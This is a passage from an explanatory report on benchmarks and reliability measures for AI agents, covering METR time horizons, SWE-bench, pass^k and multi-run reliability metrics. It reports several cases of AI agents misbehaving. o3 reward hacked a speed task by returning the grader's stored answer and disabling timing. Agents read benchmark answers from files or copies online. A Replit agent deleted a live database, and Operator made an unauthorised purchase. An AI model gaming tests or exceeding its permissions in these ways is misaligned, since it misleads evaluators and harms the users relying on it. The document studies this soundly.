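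The change matters most for high reliability. With a 50% horizon of 12 hours, the half-life model puts the 99% horizon at about ten minutes, and a Weibull curve with *κ* = 0.6 puts it at 37 seconds. Hamilton found that the Weibull curve and METR's curve fitted the data about equally well, yet by Ord's estimate the two curves' 99% horizons differ by a factor of 20. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because, as it explains in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

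Differences in difficulty among tasks of the same length can produce a falling curve of this shape on their own, so the curve doesn't show that the failure rate falls within a task. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and ten hours on the rest. Its overall 50% horizon is then 2 hours 36 minutes and its 80% horizon about 38 minutes, a ratio of 0.24, although its failure rate never changes during any task. Most of the long tasks it completes are of the easier kind. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote in 2025.

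*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates can exactly reproduce any METR curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. Tasks on which the failure rate rises can reproduce the same curve. The ratios for Opus 4.6 therefore can't show whether an agent's failure rate falls or rises during a task.

Tasks differ in how reliably AI systems complete them. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, only about 3% of tasks would give the same result six times in a row. Human time is also an uneven measure of difficulty. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found that tasks get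 hardly any harder for AI systems between 2 and 30 minutes, but much harder between 30 minutes and five hours. A constant failure rate per human minute therefore can't hold across that whole range.

### Whether a long task is a chain of short ones

Zhao also used METR's repeated runs to try to separate differences between tasks from changes within each task. None of the main analyses showed a falling failure rate, and for some of the strongest models the rate seemed to rise. However, these results rely on the first hour of a ten-hour task being as hard as a one-hour task, which METR's data can't confirm because each task has only one length.

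Zhao tested that assumption with chains of small calculations, each using the previous answer. The open model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times at each of two lengths. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs when the task had 24 steps, but in only 573 of 800 when the same steps began a 48-step task. A second model, gpt-oss-20b, showed a larger drop with chains of 48 and 96 steps. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of Qwen3-8B's drop, though they added only 144 tokens. They accounted for about half of gpt-oss-20b's drop.

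These were small models working without tools, so the size of the effect may not carry over to agents. The effect still contradicts both *p*ⁿ and the half-life model, in which adding work to the end of a task doesn't make the early part harder. One remedy may be to split the task. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the correct answer to step 24 and set the remaining steps as a new task, the model's error rate returned to about that of a short task. Carlini's loop similarly used fresh sessions that continued from saved files, but it relied on tests to check that the earlier work was correct.

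## Benchmarks: what share of tasks agents complete, and how long those tasks are

Most benchmarks measure the share of tasks an agent completes. METR's time horizon, which supplied most of the data in the argument over half-lives, measures the length of the tasks an agent can complete. Both measures have risen very fast, and both depend heavily on which tasks are included and how they are scored.

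### Real bugs and hidden tests

Carlos Jimenez, John Yang and colleagues released SWE-bench in October 2023. They started with about 90,000 pull requests (proposed code changes) from 12 popular Python projects and kept those that fixed a reported problem and came with new tests, which left 2,294 tasks.

In each task, the agent gets the bug report and the whole project as it stood before the fix, but it doesn't see the human developer's tests. Software then applies the agent's patch and runs two groups of tests. The first group failed before the human fix and passed after it, so these tests check that the bug is gone. The second group passed both before and after, so these check that nothing else broke. A task counts as solved only if every test in both groups passes, and the agent's score is the percentage of tasks it solves. The projects average more than 400,000 lines of code and the human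 fixes average about 33 lines, so much of the work is finding the right place to make a change.

| Date | System | Version of SWE-bench | Solved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| October 2023 | Claude 2, writing a patch in one go | Original | 2% |
| Spring 2024 | SWE-agent with GPT-4 | Original | 12% |
| August 2024 | GPT-4o | Verified | 33% |
| October 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Verified | 49% |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Verified | 75% |
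| November 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Verified | 81% |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | Verified | 94% |

The Verified version dates from August 2024, when OpenAI hired 93 developers to check 1,699 of the tasks. OpenAI threw out 68% of them, mostly because the bug report was too vague or the tests could reject a correct fix, and kept 500 of the rest. GPT-4o scored about twice as high on these 500 as on the original set.

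By late 2025, SWE-bench Verified could no longer distinguish between the best models. A score near 80% on its 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, and the leading models' scores were often closer together than that. Many of the tasks these models still failed were faulty. OpenAI stopped reporting its scores on the benchmark in February 2026.

OSWorld, released in April 2024, tests how well agents use a desktop computer. It has 369 tasks, such as editing a spreadsheet or changing a browser setting, which the agent carries out on a virtual machine with mouse and keyboard. A script then checks whether the resulting files and settings are right. At release, people completed 72% of the tasks and the best model completed 12%. GPT-5.4 reached 75% on a corrected version in March 2026. But the research group Epoch AI found that an agent could do about 15% of the tasks from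 the command line alone, and could replace much of the clicking with scripts in another 30%. A high score is therefore weaker evidence that an agent can handle a visual interface than it seems.

### How a score can mislead

Agents sometimes pass a benchmark task because they have seen the answer. Aleithan and colleagues (2024) read the patches that SWE-agent with GPT-4 had used to pass SWE-bench tasks, and found that in 33% of cases the bug report or its comments already contained the fix. Another 31% of the patches were wrong or incomplete but passed because the tests were weak. Excluding both groups lowered the score from 12% to about 4%. Models can also learn answers in training, because the projects are public. In February 2026, OpenAI reported that every leading model it checked, including its own GPT-5.2, could reproduce the human fix or other details of some tasks word for word.

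Faulty graders can push scores down as well as up. OpenAI audited 138 tasks in SWE-bench Verified that models often failed, and found serious faults in 59% of them. In one task, the hidden tests look for a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. The faulty tasks make up about 82, or 16%, of the benchmark's tasks. An agent that has not seen the fixes should therefore find it hard to score much above 84%. Scores in the nineties may partly reflect memorised fixes, though a model can sometimes guess what a narrow test expects.

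Agents can also cheat the grader. In June 2025, METR found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so in 39 of 128 runs on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks. In one task, which was to make a program faster, the model found the correct answer that the grader had already computed, returned it, and disabled the step that made the timing accurate. On HCAST, a broader set of software tasks, METR caught the same model cheating in only 8 of 1,087 runs. Agents can often see the scoring code on RE-Bench, which probably explains much of the difference.

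A patch can pass every test without cheating and still be unusable. For a 2026 METR study, four maintainers from three of the SWE-bench projects reviewed 296 patches by AI agents. They rejected roughly half of those that had passed the tests, some for poor code quality and others because they broke something or didn't really fix the bug. The maintainers also accepted only 68% of the human patches that the projects had already adopted, and METR adjusted its estimate to account for this. The agents had no chance to revise their work after a review, as a human contributor would, so the study doesn't show that they can't write acceptable patches. It does show that an agent scoring 80% on SWE-bench has fixed far fewer than 80% of the bugs to the maintainers' standards.

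### Measuring tasks by how long people take

Scores of 80% on SWE-bench and OSWorld describe different abilities, and neither indicates how much work an agent can take on. METR's time horizon expresses this in the working time of a skilled person, a scale people already understand.

In METR's original paper, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people with relevant expertise on HCAST, RE-Bench and 66 new, shorter tasks. The tasks mostly involve software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program scores each result. METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. According to Nguyen and Fithian, there are typically about four human attempts per task. METR leaves out failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which gives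 one very slow person less influence than an ordinary average would. For 29% of the tasks, METR had too few usable attempts and relied on an expert's estimate of the time instead.

To test an agent, METR connects a model to a scaffold, adjusts the setup on a small group of practice tasks, then runs the agent six times on each test task, up to a limit on tokens and time. Staff and software search the roughly one thousand runs for reward hacking, and reviewers change the score where they find it.

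METR then fits a logistic curve to each model's results. If *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person *t* minutes, the curve is

log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *α* − *β* log₂ *t*.

The left side is the log-odds of success. The number *α* reflects how good the model is, and *β* is how much the log-odds fall each time the task gets twice as long. Some tasks are close variants of one another, so METR gives tasks from large families less weight. At *p* = 0.5 the left side is zero, and at *p* = 0.8 it is log 4, or about 1.39. The two horizons are therefore

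*t*₅₀ = 2^(*α*/*β*) and *t*₈₀ = 2^((*α* − 1.39)/*β*).

METR originally reported a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes for GPT-5, as tdo (2025) relayed in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. These two points give *β* ≈ 0.565 and *α* ≈ 4.01, which determine the rest of the curve.

| Time a skilled person needs | GPT-5's predicted success rate |
| --- | --- |
| 5 minutes | 94% |
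| 25 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 66% |
| 2 hours 17 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 26% |

The success rate falls slowly as tasks get longer. GPT-5 had about a 25% chance of completing a full day's work, compared with 9% under the half-life model, but it also failed about one in 16 five-minute tasks.

### What a time horizon does not mean

The hours in a two-hour horizon measure a task's difficulty, not how long the agent runs. METR finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on tasks they complete. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, not as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already been tried.

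The people in the comparison also start each task unfamiliar with the project, like a new hire or a freelancer, and METR thinks they probably take longer than someone who already knows it. An agent with an eight-hour horizon may therefore be unable to do the work an experienced employee does in a day.

The number applies only to tasks like METR's. When METR estimated horizons in other fields, it found similar exponential growth but very different levels, and it expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. In some fields the measure hardly works, because the time a task takes people is a poor guide to whether an AI system can do it. Nguyen and Fithian point out that this was true in METR's own study of video understanding and in a 2026 study of a broad range of workplace tasks by Mertens and colleagues.

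### From one hour to 27

In March 2025, the best model METR had tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of about an hour. Horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

The first large revision came in January 2026, when METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, raising the total from 170 to 228. METR made most of the removals and changes because tasks were confusing, had scoring errors or were easy to reward-hack. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31, and the other lengths were estimates.

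| Model | 50% horizon, original tasks | 50% horizon, revised tasks | 95% interval, revised tasks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5 min | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 7 min |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 min | 1 h | 32 min to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 1 h 34 min | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 18 min | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

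The models had not changed, yet GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and that of the March 2023 GPT-4 fell by 35%. Because the estimates for old models fell and those for new models rose, progress looked faster. The estimated doubling time dropped from 165 days to 131 for the period since 2023, and from 109 to 89 for the period since 2024. METR thinks the new tasks probably had a slightly different spread of difficulty, and says it should define more carefully which tasks it wants to measure. The software that ran the tests had also changed, but three models got nearly the same results on the new tasks with either version.

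When METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview in May 2026, it warned that even with the new tasks it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The strongest models were completing most of the long tasks, leaving too few failures to estimate the task length at which they succeed 50% of the time. Adding longer tasks would help, but timing people on them is slow. If two people each attempt 50 tasks of 32 hours, that is 3,200 hours of skilled work.

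METR published a harder set of tasks in November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models now reach up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That is about three and a half working days, a little less than the "work week" in some press accounts. The doubling time, about 110 days, falls between the two figures from January, so it isn't clear evidence that growth has sped up again. It does fit the longer record, since going from one hour to 27 at that rate would take about 17 months, and the two reports are 20 months apart.

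The human times behind the 27-hour figure are less well measured than those behind the one-hour figure. Faisal (2026) notes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most of the human times in the new set are estimates.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR also added a few tasks that no program can score. In one, models design a new AI evaluation that METR could use in its own research, and METR's staff mark the designs. Models were "clearly below the bar" on this task a year earlier, but newer ones such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar", according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises reporting by MIT Technology Review.

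Press accounts of the outcome differ slightly: Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, while Faisal reports that none was good enough for METR to use. Faisal's account fits better with "borderline above the bar", since a design may contain a good idea and still not be worth running. On either account, the trend is upwards and the current level is low. Models also did worse than people at another task, scoring philosophical arguments.

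The difference probably comes from training, since reinforcement learning favours work that a program can check quickly, and a choice of research direction can't be checked that way. Epoch AI found a similar pattern in a separate study of several measures of AI progress. Progress had accelerated on three of them, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, and Epoch AI cautioned that it may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check.

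No one yet knows how fast agents' judgment is improving. METR has only a few tasks that test it and no equivalent of a time horizon for them, because the quality of an evaluation design doesn't depend in any simple way on the hours someone spent on it. Matt Putz of METR told MIT Technology Review that tasks like these are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify".

### Does the curve fit?

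The time horizon is a statistical estimate, and in late 2026 two re-analyses tested how much it depends on METR's choices.

Nguyen and Fithian used METR's public data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They object to the straight line in METR's formula, where every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount. They replaced log₂ *t* with a flexible curve that all the systems share, fitted it to some families of tasks and tested it on the rest. The curve predicted success better than the straight line on all 12 of their measures. They don't dispute the exponential growth. METR fits each model's curve without using its release date, so the method doesn't force the horizons to rise steadily over time.

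The flexible curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so moving from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours. Both are tenfold jumps and look the same on METR's chart. Using the flexible curve mainly changes the estimates for models from around the time of GPT-4, whose horizons were between 2 and 15 minutes. For the strongest systems in the data, the straight and flexible versions nearly coincide, so the recent horizon estimates change little. But Nguyen and Fithian see no reason to assume that the line stays straight for tasks of more than 30 hours, for which nobody has data yet.

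They also show that repeated runs on the same task are not independent. If they were, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts at a task would be all successes or all failures, but 83% are. Six runs on one task therefore provide far less information than single runs on six different tasks, and only adding more tasks can narrow the wide intervals by much.

METR had already tested some of this in its March 2026 note on modelling assumptions. Fitting a separate flexible curve for each model did not improve predictions, but using a single slope for all models did. Nguyen and Fithian used the single-slope version as their baseline and improved on it by fitting one flexible curve shared by all the models.

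The second re-analysis, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), examines the measure of how long people take to complete the tasks. METR treats these times as exact, but they come from a few attempts or from an estimate. Including this uncertainty widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. A systematic error in the times as large as the typical difference between two people would raise or lower every horizon by a factor of 2.3.

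METR also leaves out failed human attempts when it estimates how long a task takes. If one person finishes a task in two hours and another gives up after six, the failed attempt is evidence that the task takes longer than two hours. Counting such attempts raises the horizons by 28% to 47%. However, METR notes that people who knew the project would have been faster, which would shorten the horizons. Nobody has measured the size of this second effect, so it isn't clear whether the published horizons are too low or too high.

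The doubling time is much more reliable. It changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the human times are wrong by the same factor, every horizon shifts by that factor and the growth rate stays the same. Only an error that varies with task length can change it. ErnestScribbler describes one that the public data can't rule out. METR may have given its harder tasks to more skilled people, which would make the human times too short for the long tasks. Real growth would then be faster than the chart shows.

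Neither re-analysis can settle whether the tasks resemble the work people want done.

### Work inside OpenAI and Google

In November 2026, OpenAI published figures on work its researchers had given to agents, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026). A task counts as a success if the agent completes it without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the success rates in the first two rows below. The last two rows are a rough calculation with METR's formula, treating every task in a group as if it had the group's midpoint length on a log scale, which is 2.8 hours for one group and 5.7 hours for the other.

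| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success on tasks of 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| Success on tasks of 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |
| Implied 50% horizon | about 50 min | about 2 h 15 min |
| Implied 80% horizon | about 13 min | about 16 min |

The implied 50% horizon is about a twelfth of the 27-hour horizon on METR's new tasks. It more than doubled in seven months, while the 80% horizon barely changed. Agents were completing many more long tasks, but by this calculation they remained unreliable on fairly short ones. OpenAI's researchers also changed what they delegated during the year, so some of the improvement may come from choosing more suitable tasks.

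In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026), an author and investor, uses the 80% level to argue that benchmarks and the forecasts based on them badly overstate what agents can do. He compares OpenAI's data, and similar data from Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon, with horizons extrapolated from METR's chart. For the same models, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's internal one and 41 times Google's. The best model available on 1 September has an extrapolated horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply real 80% horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Faisal quotes an adjusted figure of 16 minutes for OpenAI.

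The gap is real, but these ratios are a poor guide to its size. Naam's comparison figures come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks, converted into hours, and not from METR's measurements. The longest 80% horizon in METR's analyses of Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, was an hour and a half. Doubling every 3.6 months from there would give five or six hours by 1 September, far below 26.7.

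The 80% level is also very sensitive to failures unrelated to task length. Researchers sometimes ask for things that turn out to be impossible, or describe them badly. If one delegated task in ten can't be done as stated, an agent has to complete 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. If more than one in five can't be done, no agent has an 80% horizon. METR removes such tasks from its set when it finds them.

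Success also varies widely with the kind of work. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on inference, the software that runs finished models. A single horizon for all research work averages over these differences, so it can change with the mix of tasks even if the agents stay the same.

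OpenAI accepts that its models do worse on tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks. METR had made much the same point before these figures appeared. It describes its tasks on its website as much "cleaner" than real economically valuable work, and it found in its 2025 paper that agents did worse on messier tasks. Naam credits METR with understanding the problem and trying to fix it, and mostly criticizes people who extrapolate from the chart as if it described ordinary work.

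Companies' broader claims need the same care. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (2026) announced that the company had reached its goal of an automated "research intern" that could carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. A month later, its agents were completing about a third of the four-to-eight-hour tasks its researchers gave them. Both statements can be true, because an agent can complete some tasks that take several days and still fail most tasks that take a single day.

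## Repeated-run tests: whether agents succeed every time

Of two agents that each complete 90% of their tasks, one might solve the same nine in ten on every attempt, while the other might have a 10% chance of failing any task. A user can learn which jobs to give the first agent, but the second may mishandle a refund on Thursday that it handled correctly on Monday. Neither an average over tasks nor METR's 80% time horizon can distinguish the two agents.

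### Pass@k and pass^k

Researchers tell such agents apart by running each task several times. Pass@*k* is the chance that at least one of *k* attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^*k* is the chance that all *k* succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, then

pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* and pass^*k* = *p*^*k*.

A benchmark's score is the average of these values over its tasks. When *k* is 1, both equal the ordinary success rate.

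| Agent | Average success | pass@8 | pass^8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Succeeds 90% of the time on every task | 90% | over 99.9% | 43% |
| Always solves 90% of tasks and never the rest | 90% | 90% | 90% |

Real agents fall in between. In METR's repeated runs on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, for example, GPT-5 had a pass^6 of about 33% and a pass@6 of about 67%.

Pass@*k* is the useful figure when something can pick out the successful attempt. For example, a proof checker can identify one correct proof among many failed attempts. A customer-service agent has no equivalent check, and its first attempt already transfers the money.

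To estimate pass^*k* from *n* runs with *c* successes, researchers calculate the share of possible groups of *k* runs in which every run succeeded, which is (*c* choose *k*) / (*n* choose *k*). With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but this method overestimates pass^2 on average when there are few runs.

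### τ-bench

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024) introduced pass^*k* in *τ-bench*, a customer-service benchmark from the company Sierra. In each task, a language model plays a customer with a request, such as moving a flight to an earlier time. The agent talks to the customer, looks things up and changes a database, and must follow a written policy on matters such as refunds. When the conversation ends, software compares the database with the correct final state.

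The shop in the retail half has 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent has 15 tools, seven of which can change the database. There are 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. According to *MUA-RL* (2025), a paper on training agents for this kind of conversation, each task has a single correct outcome under the policy.

GPT-4o, one of the best models of the time, completed fewer than half of the tasks, and its pass^8 in retail was below 25%. Some of the variation between runs came from the simulated customer, which can word things differently each time, as real customers do, so pass^*k* here measures how well an agent copes with both its own variation and the customer's.

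The database check has gaps, since an agent that skips an identity check still passes if it makes the right change. Some of the benchmark's answers were also wrong, and a 2025 audit by Cuadron and colleagues found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks. Researchers still use the benchmark, and *CAST* (August 2026), a paper on training tool-using agents, reports pass^*k* on it. A successor, τ²-bench, adds 114 telecom tasks in which the customer can use tools too, as in technical support.

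### Twelve measures of reliability

Repeating a task under identical conditions tests only one part of reliability. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) drew four dimensions of reliability from how industries such as aviation and nuclear power judge their systems, and divided them into twelve metrics. Each metric runs from 0 to 1, and higher is better.

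| Dimension | Metric | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consistency | Outcome | Whether a task gets the same result, pass or fail, on every run |
| | Action mix | Whether runs use the same kinds of action in similar proportions |
| | Action order | Whether runs take those actions in the same sequence |
| | Resources | How little cost, time and number of calls vary |
| Robustness | Faults | How much accuracy survives when tools fail |
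| | Environment | How much survives a change in data formats or tool names |
| | Prompt | How much survives a rewording of the request |
| Predictability | Calibration | Whether the agent succeeds on 80% of the tasks where it states 80% confidence |
| | Discrimination | Whether successes get higher stated confidence than failures |
| | Brier score | How close stated confidence comes to the actual result, task by task |
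| Safety | Compliance | The share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule |
| | Harm severity | How mild the violations are in the remaining tasks |

For outcome consistency, let *p̂*ₜ be the share of runs in which the agent succeeded on task *t*, out of *T* tasks. Then

*C* = (1/*T*) Σ (2*p̂*ₜ − 1)².

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all five results are the same, 0.36 if one differs, and 0.04 if they split three to two. A task that the agent fails every time also scores 1, because the score is meant to measure consistency separately from skill.

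The separation is only partial, because accuracy still limits how low the score can go. An agent with 95% accuracy can't score below 0.81, however its failures are distributed, while one with 50% accuracy can score anything from 0 to 1.

Prompt robustness is a ratio of accuracies:

*R* = min(accuracy on reworded requests / accuracy on the original requests, 1).

An agent that falls from 80% to 68% scores 0.85. The other two robustness metrics use the same formula with a different disturbance. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide catastrophic behavior that occurs only 1% of the time.

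They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first was the 26 airline tasks from τ-bench that the audit had found to be sound. The second was 165 questions from GAIA, at three levels of difficulty. GAIA questions are simple for people, who typically get more than 90% right, but they take several steps, such as finding a fact on a website and combining it with figures from an attached spreadsheet. Each has a short answer that software can check.

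Each agent attempted every task five times. GPT-4o reworded each request five ways, adding typos, abbreviations and asides like those of real users. In other runs, the team's software made tool calls time out or return errors, or it renamed a field from `flight_number` to `flightNumber` and changed a time from 14:00 to 2:00 PM. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and GPT-4o searched the record of the run for rules the agent had broken.

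### What the runs showed

Newer models were much more accurate but only slightly more reliable. On τ-bench, the overall reliability score improved moderately over the two years, and on GAIA it barely changed. The Princeton team's online table of results, the *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, reports that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable on GAIA than the models they replaced.

The size of the lag depends on how the team built the reliability score. Across the 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability only from 0.69 to 0.87. Even weak agents score close to 1 on some robustness metrics, so the average has less room to rise than accuracy does. The scores for individual dimensions are more informative than the average.

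Consistency improved least. The most accurate agent in the table completed 80% of its tasks and scored 0.85 for outcome consistency. By the formula, its five runs had mixed results on between 16% and 23% of tasks, and it solved between 61% and 75% of tasks all five times. The least accurate agent scored nearly as high, at 0.80, because it failed most tasks every time.

Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action from run to run, but in a different order. The tokens and time they used also varied a lot, especially on GAIA. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The team suggests that larger models vary more between runs because they have more ways to solve a problem.

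These figures replace lower ones from the preprint, whose formula overestimated the variance of the five runs by a quarter. This error pushed the score of any task with mixed results below zero, and the software then raised it to zero, so a task with four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. *New Paper*, the team's blog post on the preprint, gave a range of 30% to 75% for outcome consistency, while the corrected table gives 55% to 87%. Part of the increase comes from newer models.

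The team also found that agents could get GAIA's answers from a file they were able to open, and that many runs went straight to a website with a copy of the benchmark. An agent that finds the answer on only some runs looks inconsistent as well as more capable than it is. The published version closes both routes.

**Robustness** scores, averaged over the 15 agents in Princeton's table, were 0.97 for tool faults, 0.95 for changed formats and 0.86 for reworded requests. Rewording hurt performance more on GAIA than on τ-bench. The team attributes this to the difference in tasks: an airline request in τ-bench leads to a small set of possible tool calls however the customer phrases it, while a slightly different reading of a GAIA question can start a completely different web search.

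The fault test injects a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to the published pseudocode, the software then retries each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on successive tries. About a tenth of the faults (0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3) reach the agent, so it sees an error on roughly 2% of its calls. High scores on this test show that agents can handle an occasional error, but they are weak evidence that agents can handle an outage.

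The rewordings weren't always equivalent to the originals either. One GAIA-style example asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. A reworded version mentions both France and Paris, which gives away two of the steps. Rewordings like this would make agents look more robust than they are, while rewordings that lose information would make them look more fragile.

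**Predictability** improved in that the stated confidence of newer models, particularly Claude models, is closer to their actual success rate, although most agents remained badly overconfident on τ-bench. Discrimination, the chance that a randomly chosen success had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, has improved on τ-bench but has stalled or worsened on GAIA. The most accurate agent in Princeton's table had a discrimination score of 0.54, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

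This limits what a user can do with the better calibration. An agent that reports 80% confidence on every task and succeeds on 80% of them is perfectly calibrated, but its user still has to check every result because the confidence scores don't show which 20% failed.

**Safety** clearly improved, with the latest models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation for every model was getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding too much. The team describes most violations as low to moderate in severity. In Princeton's table, the middle-ranking agent scored 0.47 for harm severity, which means its average violation was slightly worse than "medium" on the judge's scale.

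Scores also depend heavily on the type of task. Princeton's *Agent* page for GPT-5.5 lists consistency scores of 0.84 on one benchmark and 0.61 on the other.

### Does better accuracy make reliability redundant?

Reliability would take care of itself if models improved until agents never failed. Such an agent would be perfectly consistent and could truthfully claim complete confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept this but consider it irrelevant in practice, because agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks and researchers keep writing harder ones. Until agents are perfect, two with the same accuracy can need very different handling. If one always fails on the same tasks, for example, a company can identify those tasks and route them to a person.

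I think the objection is partly right about outcome consistency, which has to rise as accuracy approaches 100%. It is weaker for the other metrics. An agent can be accurate on a benchmark's wording and still fail when a customer uses abbreviations, and discrimination scores on GAIA did not improve as accuracy rose.

A second objection is that consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produced the same ideas every time would score well but be useless, and an agent that tries different routes may find a better one. The team responds that users should weight the metrics to suit the job or leave some out. That is reasonable, but it means the overall score, which weights the metrics equally, isn't tailored to any particular job.

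How much reliability a job needs also depends on whether a person checks the agent's work before it takes effect. A programmer who reviews a coding assistant's suggestions can tolerate bad ones, but an unattended agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be unusable. Rabanser and colleagues argue that tests like theirs could have given warning of failures such as a Replit agent's deletion of a live database and an unauthorised purchase by OpenAI's Operator.

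The evidence comes from only two benchmarks with one scaffold each, and neither scaffold was a commercial product such as Claude Code or Codex. With only 26 airline tasks, an accuracy of 80% has a standard error of about eight percentage points, and repeating the same tasks does little to reduce it. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, judged the safety of models two years newer. Where possible, the team set the models to pick the most probable token at every step, which removes most of the randomness. Deployed agents often run with more randomness, so they may be less consistent than the agents tested.

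### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a Google DeepMind benchmark, applies pass^*k* to models without tools. It contains 544 prompts that most people can answer easily. In one, the model sees a photograph and must say how many of the mugs at the front have no steam rising from them. The prompts form 136 families of four, each with an original question and three close variants.

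| Measure | Five best of 18 models |
| --- | --- |
| Right on a single try | 96% to 98% |
| Right at least once in four tries, by family | 100% |
| Right consistently, across repeated tries and variants | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

Four tries at each of a family's four prompts make 16 answers. If a model got 3% of answers wrong at random, it would get all 16 right in only 61% of families. The best models did so in far more families than that, so their errors must be concentrated in particular families. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning time helped much less with it than with text. These visual errors matter for agents that operate a computer from screenshots, although the exam didn't test any such agents.

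Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, names GPT-6.2 Astra as the model that reached 92.4%. The exam consists of easy questions that models are unusually likely to miss. Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had got it wrong at least once in four tries, and if a failure would look absurd to an ordinary person. The score therefore doesn't mean that the model fails 8% of easy questions in general. The results show that the best models can answer nearly all of the exam's questions but don't always do so. They don't show how often such questions come up in ordinary use.

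### When agents see one another's work

All the tests described so far run each agent alone, and the formula for pass^*k* treats the attempts as independent. Agents that work together may not fail independently. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together. If an agent and a second agent checking its work each missed 10% of errors independently, only 1% would get past both, but if they missed the same errors, the second agent would catch almost nothing that the first had missed.

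Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, tested whether agents copy one another's cheating, a different kind of dependence. The Harvard Business School study ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents, counting each agent once per round it worked. Vaid fixed the design and predictions before running each experiment.

Every agent got a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed it. Under the instructions, agents were not to modify tests or "special-case test inputs", and had to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent cheated if it wrote code that returned the wrong answer to pass the test, instead of honestly submitting correct code that failed it or reporting the fault.

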